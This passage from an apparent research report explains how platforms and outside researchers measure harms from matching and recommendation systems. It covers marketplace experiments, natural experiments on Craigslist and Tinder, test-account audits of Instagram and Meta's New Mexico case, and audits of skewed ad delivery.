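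The full bias was probably larger, because guests also compare homes in different clusters. Interference appeared worse where there were few guests relative to homes, at 29 percent against 12 percent elsewhere, but the difference was not statistically significant. Holtz and colleagues cite earlier work in which ordinary marketplace tests overstated effects by up to 100 percent. In the ride-hailing example, the entire apparent benefit is false, so the 20 percent figure does not show how wrong a safety test could be.

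Clustering makes an experiment much less precise. The clustered part of the Airbnb test contained almost 2 million listings but only 5,960 clusters, and a company that randomises cities may have only a few dozen.

### Switching the system on and off

A switchback experiment randomises time periods, which lets a company get more comparisons from one city. *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (Bojinov, Simchi-Levi and Zhao, 2020) gives the example of a ride-hailing company that chooses at random whether to use a new system in each period. Over two weeks, one-hour periods provide 336 observations. All riders and drivers in the city use the same system at any moment, so treated riders can't take the safer drivers from control riders.

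The main difficulty is carryover, in which one period affects the next. If the new dispatch has moved most drivers to the suburbs by five o'clock, the old dispatch starts the next hour with drivers in the wrong places. Bojinov and colleagues cite evidence that the effect of surge pricing usually fades within one or two hours, and offer a way to estimate how long an effect lasts.

*Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing* (2022) considers a test that compares a simple matching rule with one that plans ahead. An analysis that ignores carryover may severely underestimate the benefit of planning, because each rule starts from the situation the other left. With a standard switchback, the error shrinks no faster than 1 divided by the cube root of the experiment's length. Halving the error therefore requires a test at least eight times as long, compared with four times for an average of independent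 observations. Discarding the data from a burn-in period just after each switch reduces the error considerably.

Switchback experiments suit ride-hailing better than dating or holiday rentals. Airbnb guests often return to the site for days or weeks before they book, so they may see both versions. A person who meets an abuser through a dating app may not be harmed until months later, after the app has switched versions many times. The company could trace the harm to the hour when the two were introduced, but not to everything else the person saw while deciding whom to trust.

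### Choosing which side to randomise

A marketplace can also randomise either its customers or the items they choose from. Suppose 100 travellers will each book one of 1,000 rooms whatever happens, and the site tests a badge that makes rooms look more attractive. If it puts badges on half the rooms, those rooms might get 75 bookings and the others 25, so the badge seems to triple demand. If it instead shows badges to half the travellers, both groups book equally often, which is correct because the badge creates no new bookings.

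Johari, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Design in Two-Sided Platforms*, prove a general version of this in a model of a booking site. When customers are very scarce, randomising customers gives an unbiased estimate, while randomising listings does not. When listings are very scarce, the reverse is true.

For markets between these extremes, Johari and colleagues propose randomising both sides. In a test of the badge, a traveller would see it only if both the traveller and the room were in the treatment group. Bookings of rooms without badges would then help the site estimate how much business the badge takes from them. In simulations, the best versions of this design greatly reduced bias but made the estimates somewhat less precise. The design also works only for changes that the site can apply to some pairs and not others, such as a warning about a particular match, but not a new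 search algorithm that reorders the whole list.

Many companies prefer to randomise the larger side because it gives them a bigger sample. *One-Sided Randomization in Two-Sided Platform Experiments* (Johari and Murthy, 2026) shows that the bigger sample helps little in very unbalanced markets. With 100 travellers and 1,000 rooms, for example, there can never be more than 100 bookings to learn from. The paper proves that, under fairly mild conditions, randomising the smaller side gives less bias and variance that scales no worse as the imbalance grows.

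This advice doesn't carry over directly to safety, because Johari and Murthy count matches and ignore who is matched with whom. A city may have plenty of drivers but few safe ones. Randomising riders would then give a good estimate of trips but a badly wrong estimate of incidents. To test for harm, the company needs to know whether safe partners are scarce, and it may not know which partners are safe.

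### Few experiments count harm

In their experiments, LinkedIn counted jobs, OkCupid counted conversations and Airbnb counted bookings. VK's live test of friend suggestions, published in 2026, counted the friends users accepted. Very few published experiments from 2025 and 2026 randomise introductions and count harassment, fraud or injury, although Uber has reported that its own work on risky pairings reduced incidents.

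Serious harm is hard to study through experiments because it is rare enough to require a very large sample, and much of it happens away from the app. A company that finds it also has little incentive to publish. But LinkedIn's researchers showed that data from old experiments can be used to answer new questions. A platform that has kept its records of who received which suggestions could compare how often each group later blocked or reported the people it met. This would miss victims who never report anything, and it would still need a check for interference.

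### Consent

Rudder published his post in July 2014, shortly after an outcry over a Facebook experiment that had altered the emotional tone of 689,003 people's news feeds. He defended himself by saying that everyone who uses the internet is the subject of hundreds of experiments at any given time. A commenter replied that changing what a site displays is an ordinary test, but giving people a false score is lying. Another wrote that she had turned down many men because she trusted the percentages. OkCupid told users their correct scores after the experiment, but by then some good matches may have lost interest in each other.

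University researchers normally need informed consent and approval from an institutional review board, a committee that checks the ethics of research on people. The law professors James Grimmelmann and Leslie Meltzer Henry argued that a 2002 Maryland law extended these duties to companies. In a letter reported by MediaPost, they accused Facebook and OkCupid of a "blatant violation" of that law. The state's attorney general promised to review the allegations, according to CBS News' *Md. To Review OKCupid, Facebook Consumer Studies*. Both companies denied wrongdoing, according to the University of Maryland's *Was Facebook's Secret Experiment Illegal?*

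Grimmelmann (2015), in *The Law and Ethics of Experiments on Social Media Users*, warns of "IRB laundering", in which a university avoids review and consent by leaving enough of the work to an unregulated company. MIT's review board approved the LinkedIn study, but the first round of tests was over before anyone thought of the study, so the board could not have prevented those tests.

LinkedIn did not tell members that they were in an experiment. It told the New York Times that it had followed its user agreement and answered research questions "without any experimentation on members", which is hard to reconcile with a published study of 20 million experimental subjects. If weaker ties help, members who saw fewer of them got less help, though Rajkumar said that nobody was put at a disadvantage in finding a job. A better defence is that LinkedIn didn't know in advance which version would help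 most. Aral argued that the point was to learn from the tests and then give everyone a better algorithm. By the time of the article, LinkedIn had used the findings in a tool that tells members when a contact is hiring, but had not used them to change People You May Know.

In The Hastings Center's *Clicking ‘Accept’ Is Not Informed Consent*, the bioethicist Craig Klugman objects that members would have had to read 46 pages of legal terms to learn that LinkedIn could experiment on them. They could refuse only by closing their accounts, and nobody debriefed them afterwards. He is right that a company can infer almost nothing about what people would agree to from their acceptance of such terms.

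Even if a platform asked each participant properly, matching would raise its own consent problem, because a member who agrees to receive experimental suggestions can't agree on behalf of the people suggested. Those outside the treatment group may also have the most to lose. In the ride-hailing example, incidents in the control group rise from 200 to 300 because the company has sent the safer drivers to the treatment group.

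## Natural experiments: dating apps, classified ads and follow suggestions

Few companies publish experiments that measure harm, so outside researchers look for natural experiments, in which a staggered launch or similar circumstance takes the place of random assignment. If a website opens in one city two years before another, researchers can use the second city to estimate roughly what would have happened in the first without it.

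### Comparing changes

Most of these studies use a method called difference-in-differences. In an invented example, a site for personal ads opens in Northtown but not in Southtown, and researchers count new infections in both cities in the year before the launch and the year after.

| | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northtown (site opens) | 200 | 260 | +60 |
| Southtown (no site) | 100 | 120 | +20 |
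| Difference between the changes | | | **40** |

Comparing the two cities only after the launch would mean attributing 140 infections to the site, although Northtown already had 100 more than Southtown before it. Using Northtown's increase alone would mean attributing 60, although infections were rising in Southtown too. Subtracting Southtown's increase from Northtown's corrects for both the existing gap and the shared rise, leaving 40 infections attributed to the site.

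This estimate is right only if infections in both cities would have risen by the same amount without the site, an assumption known as parallel trends. Nobody can observe what would have happened in Northtown without the site, so researchers check whether infections in the two cities followed similar trends in earlier years. This check helps but can't rule out another change in Northtown at the time of the launch, such as a new clinic that tested more people.

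The estimate also depends on whether researchers compare numbers or percentages. Infections in Southtown rose by 20 percent. If infections in Northtown would also have risen by 20 percent without the site, they would have reached 240, and the site caused 20 infections instead of 40.

### Craigslist and HIV

Craigslist, a classified ads site, started in San Francisco in 1995 and gradually opened in other cities. It carried personal ads, including a "casual encounters" section for people looking for sex. Jason Chan and Anindya Ghose used the site's gradual spread to study its effect on HIV cases in 33 US states from 1999 to 2008. They estimated that Craigslist's arrival raised cases by nearly 16 percent and, according to Pharmacy Times' *Study Suggests Craigslist Ads Increase HIV Prevalence*, attributed more than 6,000 cases a year to the personals.

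The timing of the infections is uncertain because the study used government records that combined recent infections with cases that had already progressed to AIDS, which takes about ten years on average without treatment. Someone who entered the records in 2005 could have caught the virus before Craigslist reached their state.

Greenwood and Agarwal (2016), in *Matching Platforms and HIV Incidence*, used Florida hospital records to study whether HIV cases increased after Craigslist arrived. The site opened in the Miami area in October 2002 and elsewhere in the state later. The data covered every hospital patient in Florida from 2002 to 2006, about 12 million people. The researchers counted only patients who had HIV without symptoms, since symptoms can take years to appear. An early draft, *A Double Digital Divide?* (2014), estimated an increase of 13.5 percent, or 958 additional patients.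 The final version estimated 1,149, according to Infection Control Today's *Online Hookup Sites Increase HIV Rates in Surprising Ways*.

In the draft, about three-quarters of the additional patients were African American, and the effect was also larger among people with low incomes, even though both groups used the internet less than other people. Men and women were about equally affected, although men generally face a higher risk of HIV. One possible explanation, which the Robert H. Smith School of Business (2015) says needs more research, is that men who did not publicly identify as gay met other men through such sites and then infected female partners. If so, some of the people harmed may never have used Craigslist.

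Counting patients without symptoms only reduces the timing problem, because that stage of the disease can last for years. The records also miss people who never went to hospital. On parallel trends, the draft's argument that Craigslist chose cities for the income from job ads, not for their residents' sexual habits, is plausible. But Craigslist generally opened in large cities first, and HIV may have been changing differently there anyway.

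Craigslist users also chose partners themselves, by searching a list of ads and replying to those they liked. Both studies therefore estimate the effect of making partners easier to find, not the effect of software deciding who should meet.

### Tinder on campus

Agarwal told The Diamondback (2016), a student newspaper, that the Florida study worked because Craigslist opened in stages. Other dating sites had not, which made their effects hard to estimate. Tinder, for example, which matches users only if both swipe right on each other's profiles, became available to iPhone users everywhere at once in September 2012.

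*The Impact of Dating Apps on Young Adults* (Büyükeren, Makarin and Xiong, 2026) uses a different source of variation. Tinder's founders promoted the app through fraternities and sororities, social clubs known in the US as Greek organisations. In 2013 a Tinder representative at Tufts University estimated that 80 percent of Greek students there used the app, while 40 percent of all undergraduates had downloaded it.

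The researchers compared fraternity and sorority members with other students at the same college in the same semester, before and after the summer of 2013. By then Tinder had introduced swiping and an Android version. The data came from an anonymous health survey with about 1.1 million responses from full-time undergraduates between 2008 and 2019. Before that summer, sexual activity in the two groups had followed parallel trends.

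| Outcome | Average for all students | Change for Greek students relative to others |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual partners in the past year | 1.49 | +0.22 |
| Sex in the past year | 67.4% | +3.1 percentage points |
| Living with a partner | 11.4% | No clear change |
| Abusive relationship in the past year | 10.5% | No clear change |
| Sexual assault in the past year | 8.7% | +1.9 percentage points |
| Chlamydia diagnosis or treatment in the past year | 1.3% | +0.6 percentage points |
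| Severe depression in the past 30 days | 18.7% | −1.0 percentage point |

The large increase in sexual assault could have occurred because Tinder led students to meet more people, even if the risk from each person stayed the same. Relative to the averages in the table, partners increased by about 15 percent and assaults by about 22 percent. The larger rise in assaults might suggest riskier meetings, but the averages cover all students, and some assaults may involve people the victim wouldn't count as partners. The survey counts assaults regardless of how the student met the attacker, but dating companies hold reports that could connect some assaults to particular matches.

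Part of the increase may also come from Greek students becoming more willing to report an assault. The comparison removes changes that affected everyone on a campus, but not changes that affected only Greek students. More testing could account for some of the additional chlamydia diagnoses, since Greek students also became more likely to have had an HIV test.

Mental health improved slightly, by about 0.03 standard deviations on an index of ten problems, and more clearly among women. Accounting for how much sex students had did not change this result, so Büyükeren and colleagues speculate that attention on the app improved students' self-image. The improvement was larger when the researchers left out students who had experienced sexual assault.

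Tinder also made dating more unequal. The share of students with more than eight partners rose by 0.6 percentage points from an average of 1.7 percent, an increase of about a third. The share with any partner rose by only about a twentieth. The increases were larger for men.

Because Greek students date non-Greek students, Tinder could have affected the comparison group too, which is the same interference problem that arises in experiments. The researchers repeated the analysis, limiting the comparison group to non-Greek students at colleges with smaller and smaller shares of Greek students. The estimates barely changed, even when Greek students made up an average of only about 2 percent of students at those colleges.

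They also compared whole colleges with different shares of Greek students. At colleges with many Greek students, non-Greek students also had more sexual partners after the launch. Unlike Greek students, they became more likely to live with a partner. Their mental health did not clearly change. So the results for fraternity and sorority members don't all apply to other students, and they may apply even less to people dating at 40.

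### Infections, marriage and race across counties

*Effects of Online Dating Apps on Marital and Health Outcomes* (2026) uses county-level US data and an instrumental variable, a factor that shifts how much people date online but should affect the outcome in no other way. The study finds no evidence that more online dating raises average rates of sexually transmitted disease in either the desktop era or the mobile era (2017 to 2023), but it does find increases in some subpopulations.

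This need not contradict the Tinder study. Students are a small share of most counties' populations, so an increase among them might not show up in the county average. The mobile data also begin four years after Tinder's full launch, by which time many of the people most affected had probably already joined.

In the desktop era, a 1 percent increase in online dating raised divorce rates by 0.50 percent. In the mobile era, the same increase lowered divorce rates by 0.33 percent, but it also lowered marriage rates by 0.40 percent, so the drop in divorce is not clearly a benefit.

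The county study found that mobile dating apps increased sorting by race, the tendency to pair with someone of the same race, even though online dating reaches beyond people's friends and neighbours. The apps reduced sorting by employment, and desktop dating sites reduced sorting by both employment and education.

Users' own preferences could explain the racial result. Büyükeren and colleagues cite research showing that racial preferences matter in online dating. They also cite a study of 6,000 daters whose matches closely resembled those that Gale and Shapley's method would produce. A system that gives people the partners they prefer will sort them by race if they prefer partners of their own race. Software that learns from past swipes could strengthen the pattern, but county data can't separate its effect from the users' choices.

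### Erotic ads and violence against women

Between 2002 and 2010, Craigslist had an "erotic services" section that sex workers used to find clients, and it opened at different times in different cities. In *Craigslist’s Effect on Violence Against Women*, Cunningham, DeAngelo and Tripp (2017) compared homicides across 402 cities using FBI records. They estimated that female homicides fell by 17.4 percent, starting about ten months after the section opened. Male homicides did not fall significantly, which makes a general decline in violence a less likely explanation.

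The size of the effect is hard to believe. The draft cites an estimate that clients' killings of sex workers make up 2.7 percent of female homicides. If that is right, preventing all of them would reduce female homicides by only that much. The researchers consider the estimate too low because records often fail to identify victims as sex workers. But unless the ads also protected other women, the true share would have to be more than six times as high to explain the effect.

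The result also depended heavily on how the researchers measured homicides. The estimated fall was 14.6 percent when they used the homicide rate directly, but only 1.3 and 1.1 percent in two versions that transformed the rate to handle the many months with no homicides. All three estimates were statistically significant at the 5 or 10 percent level, so the evidence for some reduction is stronger than the evidence for a large one.

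The published version, *Did Craigslist’s Erotic Services Reduce Female Homicide and Rape?* (2024), concludes that the section likely reduced female homicides by 12 to 18 percent and reported rapes by 7 to 9 percent. By then, Cunningham and colleagues had added checks for a bias that can arise when a site launches in different cities at different times. A standard analysis may compare cities that get the site later with cities that already have it, which distorts the estimate for the later cities if the site's effect is still growing in the earlier ones. The Tinder study largely avoids this bias because it uses a single launch date. Both HIV studies appeared before economists widely recognised the bias.

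The reason for any improvement in safety is also uncertain. Sex workers say that online ads let them check clients before meeting them. But in the 2017 draft, client reviews mentioned these checks no more often after the section opened, and workers who joined afterwards were less likely to make them. The researchers thought that street workers had moved indoors and that workers saw more regular clients. The published version suggests better screening as one possible explanation. Client reviews can't establish whether screening helped, because clients who are turned away don't write them.

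In March 2018 Craigslist closed its personals, and two weeks later the US government seized Backpage, then the largest site for commercial sex ads. *Internet Governance Through Site Shutdowns* (Zeng, Smith and Danaher, 2021) compared cities that had relied heavily on the two sites with cities that had used them less. It found no effect on female homicides, rapes, prostitution arrests or reports of sex trafficking. Within a month, other sites had gained nearly as many ads and visitors as the closed ones had lost.

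That result shows that the 2017 estimate can't be used to predict how many women a shutdown will endanger. It doesn't refute the estimate, because closing two sites when others remain is different from opening the first large one. Tjaden and Makin (2024), in *Negotiated Safety?*, report that greater interest in Backpage was correlated with fewer female homicides in 120 urban areas between 2004 and 2018, but other differences between places could explain this.

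Chan and Ghose found a similar contrast in their HIV study. They linked Craigslist's arrival to more HIV, but their 2017 draft linked the erotic services section to less. Much of the difference is probably explained by what would have happened without the ads. Casual encounters ads created meetings that might never have happened, while erotic services ads replaced some meetings on the street, which were more dangerous.

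### Who gained followers on Twitter

Craigslist and Tinder each introduced a whole platform, with new users, profiles, messages and a place to look for partners, so any effect of the matching algorithm is hard to separate from the effects of the rest. Twitter comes closer to isolating the algorithm's effect, because the network already existed when the company added a people recommender called "Who to Follow" on July 30, 2010.

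The feature took about a week to reach everyone. *The Effect of Recommendations on Network Structure* (Su, Sharma and Goel, 2016) compared the four weeks before the launch with the four weeks after the rollout was complete. New follows rose 22 percent, from an average of 7.7 million a day to 9.5 million. Accounts with fewer than 10,000 followers gained followers roughly 15 percent faster than before, and those with at least 100,000 gained them about 50 percent faster.

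Su and colleagues prove that, in a randomly connected network, an algorithm that suggests friends of friends recommends each account roughly in proportion to its followers. Twitter's records from 2015 showed a similar pattern, though the largest accounts received somewhat fewer suggestions per follower than smaller ones. Popular accounts' gains therefore did not come from being suggested unusually often for their size. In the earlier example of 100 people, proportional suggestions left each group's share of followers unchanged.

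On Twitter, however, large accounts had been growing more slowly. Before the launch, accounts with 100 to 1,000 followers grew by about 0.3 percent a day, and those with more than a million grew by about 0.1 percent. Suppose suggestions add another 0.05 percent a day to both:

| Followers | New followers a day without suggestions | Added by suggestions | Increase in growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 17% |
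| 2,000,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 50% |

Proportional suggestions helped popular accounts most because they cancelled part of a natural slowdown. Users also accepted suggestions of the most popular accounts more than three times as often as the average suggestion, perhaps because they recognised the names.

The network changed only a little. The share of new follows that went to accounts with at most 10,000 followers fell from 75 to 71 percent. The share that was followed back fell from 38 to 36 percent, since celebrities rarely follow their fans back. The share that completed a triangle rose from 72 to 75 percent, in line with the models of friend-of-a-friend suggestions.

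This study has no comparison group, because everyone on Twitter received the feature within about a week. The researchers could compare the network only with its own past. The recommender is a likely cause of the jump, because the change was sudden and there were no other major product launches at the time. The long-term effect is much less certain. Some people would have followed the same accounts later anyway, and without suggestions people might have used public lists of popular accounts, which could have favoured celebrities even more.

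The launch also can't show whether a different algorithm would have spread followers more evenly, because Twitter added this recommender to a network that had none. The researchers counted follows and did not measure harassment or fraud.

The Tinder survey ends in 2019 and the county data in 2023, so neither can measure the effects of AI features dating apps have introduced since then. If an app launches such a feature everywhere at once, outside researchers face the problem Agarwal described. If the app launched it first in a few randomly chosen cities, researchers could compare later infections and assaults there with those in other cities, without access to private messages.

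## Audits with test accounts and test advertisements

Researchers who can't find a staggered launch can join a platform as users, or buy advertisements on it, and record whom the software connects. In a test-account audit, they set up accounts of their own and note what the system suggests to them. A careful audit has five steps:

1. Create several accounts, preferably on separate devices, so that one account's history doesn't affect another's.
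2. Fix what each account tells the platform, such as age, location and interests.
3. Follow a script for what each account views, likes and follows.
4. Record every suggestion.
5. Compare the results with those of control accounts that differ in only one respect.

Suppose researchers open 20 accounts with a stated age of 14 and 20 with a stated age of 30, treat them otherwise identically, and record 50 suggestions for each. If 60 of the 1,000 suggestions to the younger accounts lead to adults who comment sexually on children's pictures, compared with 20 of the 1,000 to the older accounts, the lift ratio is 3. This ratio measures how much more often a system makes a risky kind of introduction to one group than to a comparison group. Without the older accounts, the researchers would know only that the system makes such introductions.

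A single recorded suggestion proves that an introduction is possible, but not how often real users receive it. A real 14-year-old has classmates, phone contacts and habits that Instagram can use to suggest accounts. For a new account that follows nobody, it has to rely mostly on popular accounts and stated interests. An audit may therefore show more strangers than most teenagers see. It could also miss dangerous suggestions, since some teenagers already follow someone whose other contacts are predators. Because no child uses the test account, an audit can record exposure to a risk but not the harm that follows.

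### Teenagers and unknown adults

In September 2024 Meta began moving teenagers on Instagram to Teen Accounts, which are private by default and accept messages only from people the teenager follows or is connected with. Two campaign groups tested these accounts in 2025.

For 5Rights Foundation's *Is Instagram now safe for teens?* (2025), three researchers ran three accounts between January and April 2025, each with a stated age between 14 and 17. They kept the default settings and chose mainstream interests such as music, fashion and sport. Instagram suggested adults' accounts as soon as the researchers signed up and kept encouraging them to connect with strangers. Some of the accounts received follow requests immediately.

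If all three accounts received such suggestions, the rate among accounts set up the same way is probably not tiny, because at a rate of 37 percent, all three would receive them only 5 percent of the time (0.37 × 0.37 × 0.37). The broad category of adults' accounts is a bigger weakness than the small sample. It includes both famous singers and predatory strangers, and a teenager who picks music and sport will see many singers and athletes. 5Rights does not count these groups separately, and it had no adult accounts for comparison. It presents its findings as what can reasonably happen and does not claim that it always happens.

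Fairplay's *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises* (September 2025) reports whether 47 of Instagram's safety features work as Meta describes them. Arturo Béjar, a former head of user safety at Facebook, tested the features with the research lab Cybersecurity for Democracy. They rated a feature red if it no longer existed or if a user could get around it in under three minutes. Thirty features were red, nine worked with serious limitations, and eight worked as advertised. Of the 24 features that concerned unwanted contact and bullying, 13 were red.

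In March 2025 an adult test account could message a teenager who didn't follow it, four years after Meta said it would prevent this. Meta had fixed the problem by June, but Instagram still suggested that the teenage accounts follow adults they didn't know, including some in other countries. Because adults can message teenagers who follow them, these suggestions can lead to the contact that the messaging rule is supposed to prevent. Instagram showed a warning for some follow requests from adult strangers, but not when it suggested the stranger itself.

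Fairplay does not say how often teenagers end up talking to adults this way, and it recommends large surveys of users to find out. Its ratings also give every feature equal weight, so a rarely used tool counts as much as a default setting that protects millions of children. Béjar told Hendrix (2025), in *Evaluating Instagram's Promises to Protect Teens*, that he brought in campaign groups because he believes only regulation will improve things. This interest in regulation is a reason to check the findings, and the testers kept screen recordings that would help others do so.

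Meta said that the report misrepresented its tools and that teenagers with the new protections had experienced less unwanted contact. It had dismissed a 2024 test of the videos Instagram recommends as "an artificial experiment that doesn't match the reality of how teens use Instagram". That objection is fair when researchers use a few accounts to estimate how common a problem is, but it doesn't refute the finding that a safeguard failed when someone tried it. Meta is best placed to say how often these problems occur, and Instagram's staff have measured some of them internally.

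Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, gave a more specific defence in testimony shown at the New Mexico trial in 2026. Asked why Instagram had kept suggesting connections between adults and teenagers, he described "proportional risk mitigation", according to Fortune (2026). Instagram tried to identify adults who might be risky and remove them from follow suggestions. That approach preserves harmless introductions, such as a teenager to an aunt, but it can't stop an adult the software hasn't identified.

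### Networks around abuse material and self-harm

In June 2023 the Wall Street Journal and the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that Instagram helped buyers and sellers of child sexual abuse material find each other. The Stanford team identified 405 accounts that advertised this material and claimed to belong to the children in it. When test accounts viewed one account in the network, Instagram immediately suggested others that appeared to buy or sell. After the test accounts followed a handful of these, it suggested many more.

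The audit showed that finding one account in these networks was enough to reach many others. A recommender that relies on shared followers would be expected to do this, since people who trade with each other tend to follow the same accounts. The audit did not show that Instagram leads ordinary users to these networks, because the testers had to find the first account themselves. Engadget's *Meta faces another lawsuit over child safety* notes that Meta responded by setting up a task force. Meta said it had taken down 27 abuse networks in the previous two years.

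In 2024, the Danish group Digitalt Ansvar created a small private network of fake Instagram profiles, some with a stated age of 13, and over a month shared 85 increasingly severe pieces of self-harm material within it. Instagram removed none of the material. Digitalt Ansvar also reported that once a profile with a stated age of 13 had befriended one member, Instagram's suggestions helped connect it with all the others.

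Meta replied that it removes material encouraging self-injury when it detects such material, and that in the first half of 2024 it had removed more than 12 million pieces of content about suicide and self-injury from Instagram, 99 percent of them before anyone reported them. That percentage covers only material that Meta eventually removed, so it can't show how much Meta missed. The 85 posts are a test of moderation, and only the friend suggestions are a test of matching. The suggestions are less surprising than they sound, because the profiles in a small closed circle have few friends outside it. Real members have other friends, who could take some of the places in the list.

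### New Mexico's decoy accounts

New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta in December 2023 after investigators posed as children on Facebook and Instagram. They created a Facebook account in August 2023 for a fictional 13-year-old girl named Issa Bee. The Albuquerque Journal's *New Mexico attorney general sues Meta, alleging child exploitation* reports that the account attracted more than 6,700 followers, most of them men aged 18 to 40. One man offered her $5,000 a week to be his "sugar baby". The investigators also created a profile for Issa's mother, which suggested that she wanted to traffic her daughter. That account reached Facebook's limit of 5,000 friends within three days, without any promotion.

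These numbers show that many adults will approach an account that appears to belong to a child, but not how they found it. Facebook may have suggested Issa to them, or they may have found the account through searches, groups or one another. According to Fox Business' *Facebook and Instagram accused of allowing predators to share tips*, the state separately alleged that Meta recommended unmoderated Facebook groups to the state's decoys, which is a more direct claim about matching. A control account for an adult woman would have helped show how much of the attention depended on Issa's age.

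The investigators registered their four fictional children with adult birth dates, according to PhoneArena's *New Mexico lawsuit claims Meta is enabling child exploitation on its platforms*. Software that relied on those dates would have treated Issa as an adult, even though her photographs clearly showed a child. Her account was therefore a poor test of the protections for teenagers who give their real age, though a better test of whether Meta notices children who give a false one.

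Before the trial, Meta spokesman Andy Stone objected that the state had used photographs of real children without consent and "aged" accounts, which he described as often hacked and resold, according to *New Mexico goes to trial to accuse Meta of facilitating child predators*. The age of an account matters because an old one may have friends and a history that a child's new account would lack. At trial, Meta's lawyers accused the state of cherry-picking evidence and running a shoddy investigation, First Amendment Watch reports. They also argued that Meta had never guaranteed absolute safety, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta Jurors Weigh $2 Billion Fine in New Mexico Kid Safety Trial*.

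A later undercover operation led to the arrest of three men who came to a motel expecting to have sex with children. Torrez says in WBUR's *Meta goes to trial in New Mexico over child-exploitation claims* (2026) that Meta already knew about these men's inappropriate contact with minors. If so, this is worse for Meta than Issa's follower count, because Meta could have removed the men without predicting which introductions were dangerous.

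The jury found that Meta had made false or misleading statements and engaged in "unconscionable" trade practices, according to DRG News (2026). It counted 75,000 violations at $5,000 each, for a penalty of $375 million (New Mexico Department of Justice, *State of New Mexico v. Meta*, 2026). In August 2026 a judge ordered Meta to pay another $567 million. Because the jury ruled on Meta's statements and business practices, its verdict doesn't establish how many of the men found a decoy through a recommendation.

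### Two advertisements, one audience

Auditors can run more controlled tests with advertisements, because they choose the audience and the platform reports who saw each advertisement. If they run two advertisements at the same time, with the same audience and budget, competition from other advertisers and the mix of people online affect both equally. Any difference in who sees them must then come from the advertisements themselves and how the platform delivers them.

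Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, spent more than $8,500 on such tests on Facebook. They advertised 11 types of job to the same people, with five different pictures for each job. Some of the audiences were extremely lopsided:

| Job advertised | Who saw the advertisements |
|---|---|
| Lumber industry | 90% men, 72% white |
| Supermarket cashier | 85% women |
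| Taxi driver | 75% Black |
| Janitor | Over 65% women, over 75% Black |

Facebook reports viewers' gender but not their race, so the researchers used voter records to build audiences that would reveal it. *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (2024) explains the technique. An auditor uploads a list of Black voters in Raleigh and white voters in Charlotte. Facebook reports where people saw the advertisement, so anyone who saw it in Raleigh must have been Black. Ali and colleagues ran each housing advertisement with two different audiences so that local tastes would not look like racial differences.

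The estimated white share of the people reached ranged from 27 percent for luxury rentals to 49 percent for cheap houses for sale. A generic advertisement that linked to Google reached roughly the same mix as the luxury rentals, perhaps because more of the Black voters on the list used Facebook. An even split is therefore a poor baseline for neutral delivery, and Ali and colleagues call delivery skewed only when two advertisements aimed at the same audience reach different mixes of people.

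Price explains part of the skew. The audience for identical advertisements was over 55 percent men when the budget was very low and under 45 percent men when it was high. Women cost more to reach, as in Lambrecht and Tucker's field test of an advertisement for science careers, so a small budget reaches fewer of them.

Ali and colleagues tested whether Facebook was only reacting to clicks by making stereotypically male and female pictures more than 98 percent transparent. People saw a blank white square, but software could still read the image. Facebook delivered the male and female versions to different audiences, so it was probably classifying the pictures automatically and predicting who would be interested before anyone had responded.

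In *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021) tested whether differences in qualifications, which Facebook could cite as a defence, explained who saw job ads on its platform. They paired jobs that need similar qualifications at employers with very different workforces. For example, delivering pizza for Domino's takes much the same skills as delivering groceries for Instacart, but 98 percent of Domino's drivers were men and more than half of Instacart's were women.

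| Job | Workforce with more women | Workforce with fewer women |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery driver | Instacart, over 50% | Domino's, 2% |
| Software engineer | Netflix, 35% | Nvidia, about 14% |
| Sales associate | Jewellery stores, 62% | Car dealerships, 18% |

The researchers ran each pair three times on Facebook and three times on LinkedIn, with a budget of $50 per advertisement. They used a standard test to check whether chance could explain the gap between two audiences:

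**Z = (p₁ − p₂) ÷ √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]**

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of each advertisement's showings that went to women, p is the share for both together, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of showings. A Z above 1.96 counts as significant. If each advertisement gets 1,000 showings, with 55 percent going to women for one and 45 percent for the other, Z is 4.5. With only 100 showings each, the same gap gives a Z of 1.4 and could easily be due to chance.

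On Facebook, all nine comparisons showed a significant skew in the direction of the existing workforces. On LinkedIn, eight of nine showed no significant skew, and the ninth barely crossed the threshold for significance. In nine tests of a fair system, at least one will cross that threshold by chance about 37 percent of the time. These results don't rule out skew on LinkedIn, because some of its advertisements received only 350 to 500 showings, too few to reliably detect a gap of 6 or 7 percentage points.

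Qualifications therefore can't explain Facebook's skew. Imana and colleagues still found significant skew for all three types of job when they changed the goal of their ads from finding people likely to apply to reaching as many people as possible.

### From audits to rulings

The campaign group Global Witness ran similar tests in the Netherlands, France, Britain, Ireland, India and South Africa. Facebook showed job advertisements for mechanics mostly to men and for preschool teachers mostly to women, according to a CNN article carried by KVIA. The tests led to complaints by women's rights groups.

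In February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled that Meta had discriminated by gender in showing job advertisements to Dutch users. MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model* explains that the discrimination was indirect, so nobody had to prove that Meta intended it. Meta had failed to show that its algorithm did not discriminate. According to Dotto's *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules* (2025), the institute said that Meta should have monitored and adjusted the algorithm. The institute's opinions are not legally binding. France's Defender of Rights, an official watchdog, reached a similar conclusion in October 2025, and Meta said it disagreed.

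A regulator that orders a platform to reduce skew needs a way to measure it. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) examines the measure Meta uses under a US settlement on housing advertisements, which compares the people who could have seen an advertisement with those who did. For gender it is

**variance = ½ × (gap in men's share + gap in women's share)**

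If the eligible audience is half men and half women, but 59 percent of showings go to men, both gaps are 9 percentage points and the variance is 9 percent. Meta has to keep the variance below 10 percent for 91.7 percent of housing advertisements with at least 1,000 showings. The advertisement in this example would pass, although men saw it 44 percent more often than women. The calculation also leaves out people whose gender Meta doesn't know. *Into the Unknown* (2026) is about this problem of missing demographic data.

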